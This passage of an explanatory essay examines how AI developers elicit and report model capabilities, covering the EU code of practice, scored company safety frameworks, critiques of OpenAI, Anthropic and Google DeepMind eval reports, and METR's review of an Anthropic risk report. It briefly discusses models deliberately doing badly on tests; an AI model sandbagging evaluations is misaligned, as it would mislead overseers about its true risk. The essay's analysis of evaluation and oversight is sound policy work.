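For the main dangers, the code also requires each company to define at least one level of risk that its model has not reached. Every company that follows the code must therefore defend a claim that its model is below some level of risk, which a lower bound can't prove. In a report to the EU's AI Office, it must justify the claim, describe how it elicited the model's abilities, and say under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail. It must also include at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can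 check whether the model gave up early or misread the task.

### What companies promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company justifies its claim that its elicitation methods match those of real attackers.

| | On elicitation | Score |
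|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Describes several methods in detail | 90% |
| Anthropic | Aims to match realistic attackers and counts widely available improvements to a model | 75% |
| Microsoft | Aims to match realistic attackers and retests at least every six months | 75% |
| Five other companies | No sign of matching methods to attackers | 0% |

OpenAI's framework also treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety work, objects that the purpose of such tests is to find an upper bound. OpenAI is right about what a test provides, but the blog is right that OpenAI needs an upper bound, or at least a good estimate of the gap between the test result and the model's full capability, before it can say that a model is below a capability threshold.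 If OpenAI suspects that a model is deliberately doing badly, the framework calls for better elicitation or "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would otherwise have scored.

These scores measure written commitments. Stelling and colleagues did not check whether companies keep them, and a company with a vague policy may still test very carefully. Anthropic has since replaced its policy with a third version, which drops its commitment to pause unilaterally, so its score applies to an older document. California can also fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which makes the commitments more meaningful but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

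Most companies also fail to plan for changes in the attackers. Ten of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on tracking risks outside the model, such as more skilled attackers or easier elicitation. Even if a company's tests perfectly match what attackers can do today, attackers might push the same model past the risk threshold a year later, while it is still on sale.

### Do the published reports support their conclusions?

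Stein-Perlman (2025), who writes AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies rarely explain how they conclude from test results that their models are safe. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, without saying which results would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported low scores on hacking tests but didn't say what score would count as dangerous.

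Stein-Perlman also complained of weak elicitation. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, but METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic said that the scores weren't directly comparable, and there may be a good reason for the difference. Still, the two testers' scores for the older model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. He picked the worst examples he could find, as he admits, because companies publish too little for anyone to check elicitation systematically.

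One reader defended the high thresholds because these tests leave out much of what real work requires, such as keeping track of a long project. That is a fair reason to set a threshold above expert performance on a quiz, but a company that relies on it should say so and explain how far above expert performance its threshold is.

The 2026 reports address this criticism only in part. One improvement is that Anthropic let METR review a section of its February 2026 risk report and see some unpublished material. Anthropic argued in that section that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate to establish this. It learned little about the overall risk from a survey of how people inside Anthropic used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".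 METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone.

METR agreed with it anyway, because METR's own later tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. The lack of reports is another null result, but a stronger one than the survey, since far more people had used the model by then. However, Anthropic did not have this evidence when it had to decide on the release.

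OpenAI didn't claim in its August announcement that Astra was below the line, so Stein-Perlman's main objection doesn't apply. The announcement also omits the scores behind OpenAI's judgement, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

### Publishing results as lower bounds

Riegler and colleagues propose that developers publish each capability result as a lower bound and disclose the test conditions. A developer would report that a model scored at least 15 per cent with one attempt per task, a basic scaffold and no further training, rather than just that it "scored 15 per cent". Readers could then see which methods had not been tried. The number of attempts alone can change a score greatly. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind changed a score on AI research tasks from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow for several attempts.

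Some of this information is already public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies have reported with what the EU's code requires. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and results from five attempts in some weapons tests.

Cost is a weak objection to disclosure, since testers already know what settings they used. It is a much stronger objection to the rest of the proposal by Riegler and colleagues, who also want independent testers to have enough resources to try what the developer didn't. Somebody has to pay for those testers' staff and computing. Stein-Perlman similarly thinks explaining results should be easy, while better elicitation and real accountability would cost more.

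Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a full account of how testers got the most out of a model would also help attackers do the same. Riegler and colleagues accept that open testing tools spread the ability to attack, and Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2025 for not describing the specific threats it was most worried about. A developer could still publish the token budget, the number of attempts and whether it had retrained the model, while keeping the prompts and software private. The EU's code already divides the information in roughly this way. Companies give the AI Office the details of the elicitation in confidence but have to publish much less, and sometimes nothing if a model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

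The public then has to rely on whoever sees the private part. METR's review suggests this can work, since METR said plainly that the argument was inadequate even though it agreed with the conclusion. But Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference. The EU's code gives some protection to outside evaluators who test a model after its release, since a company can normally delay their findings by no more than 30 business days.

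Riegler and colleagues concede that the elicitation gap is also the best argument for restricting access to a model. A company that can't tell what other people will get out of its model has good reason to limit who can use it and to monitor how they use it. A developer can do neither after releasing the weights, so Riegler and colleagues argue that it should do its elicitation testing beforehand.
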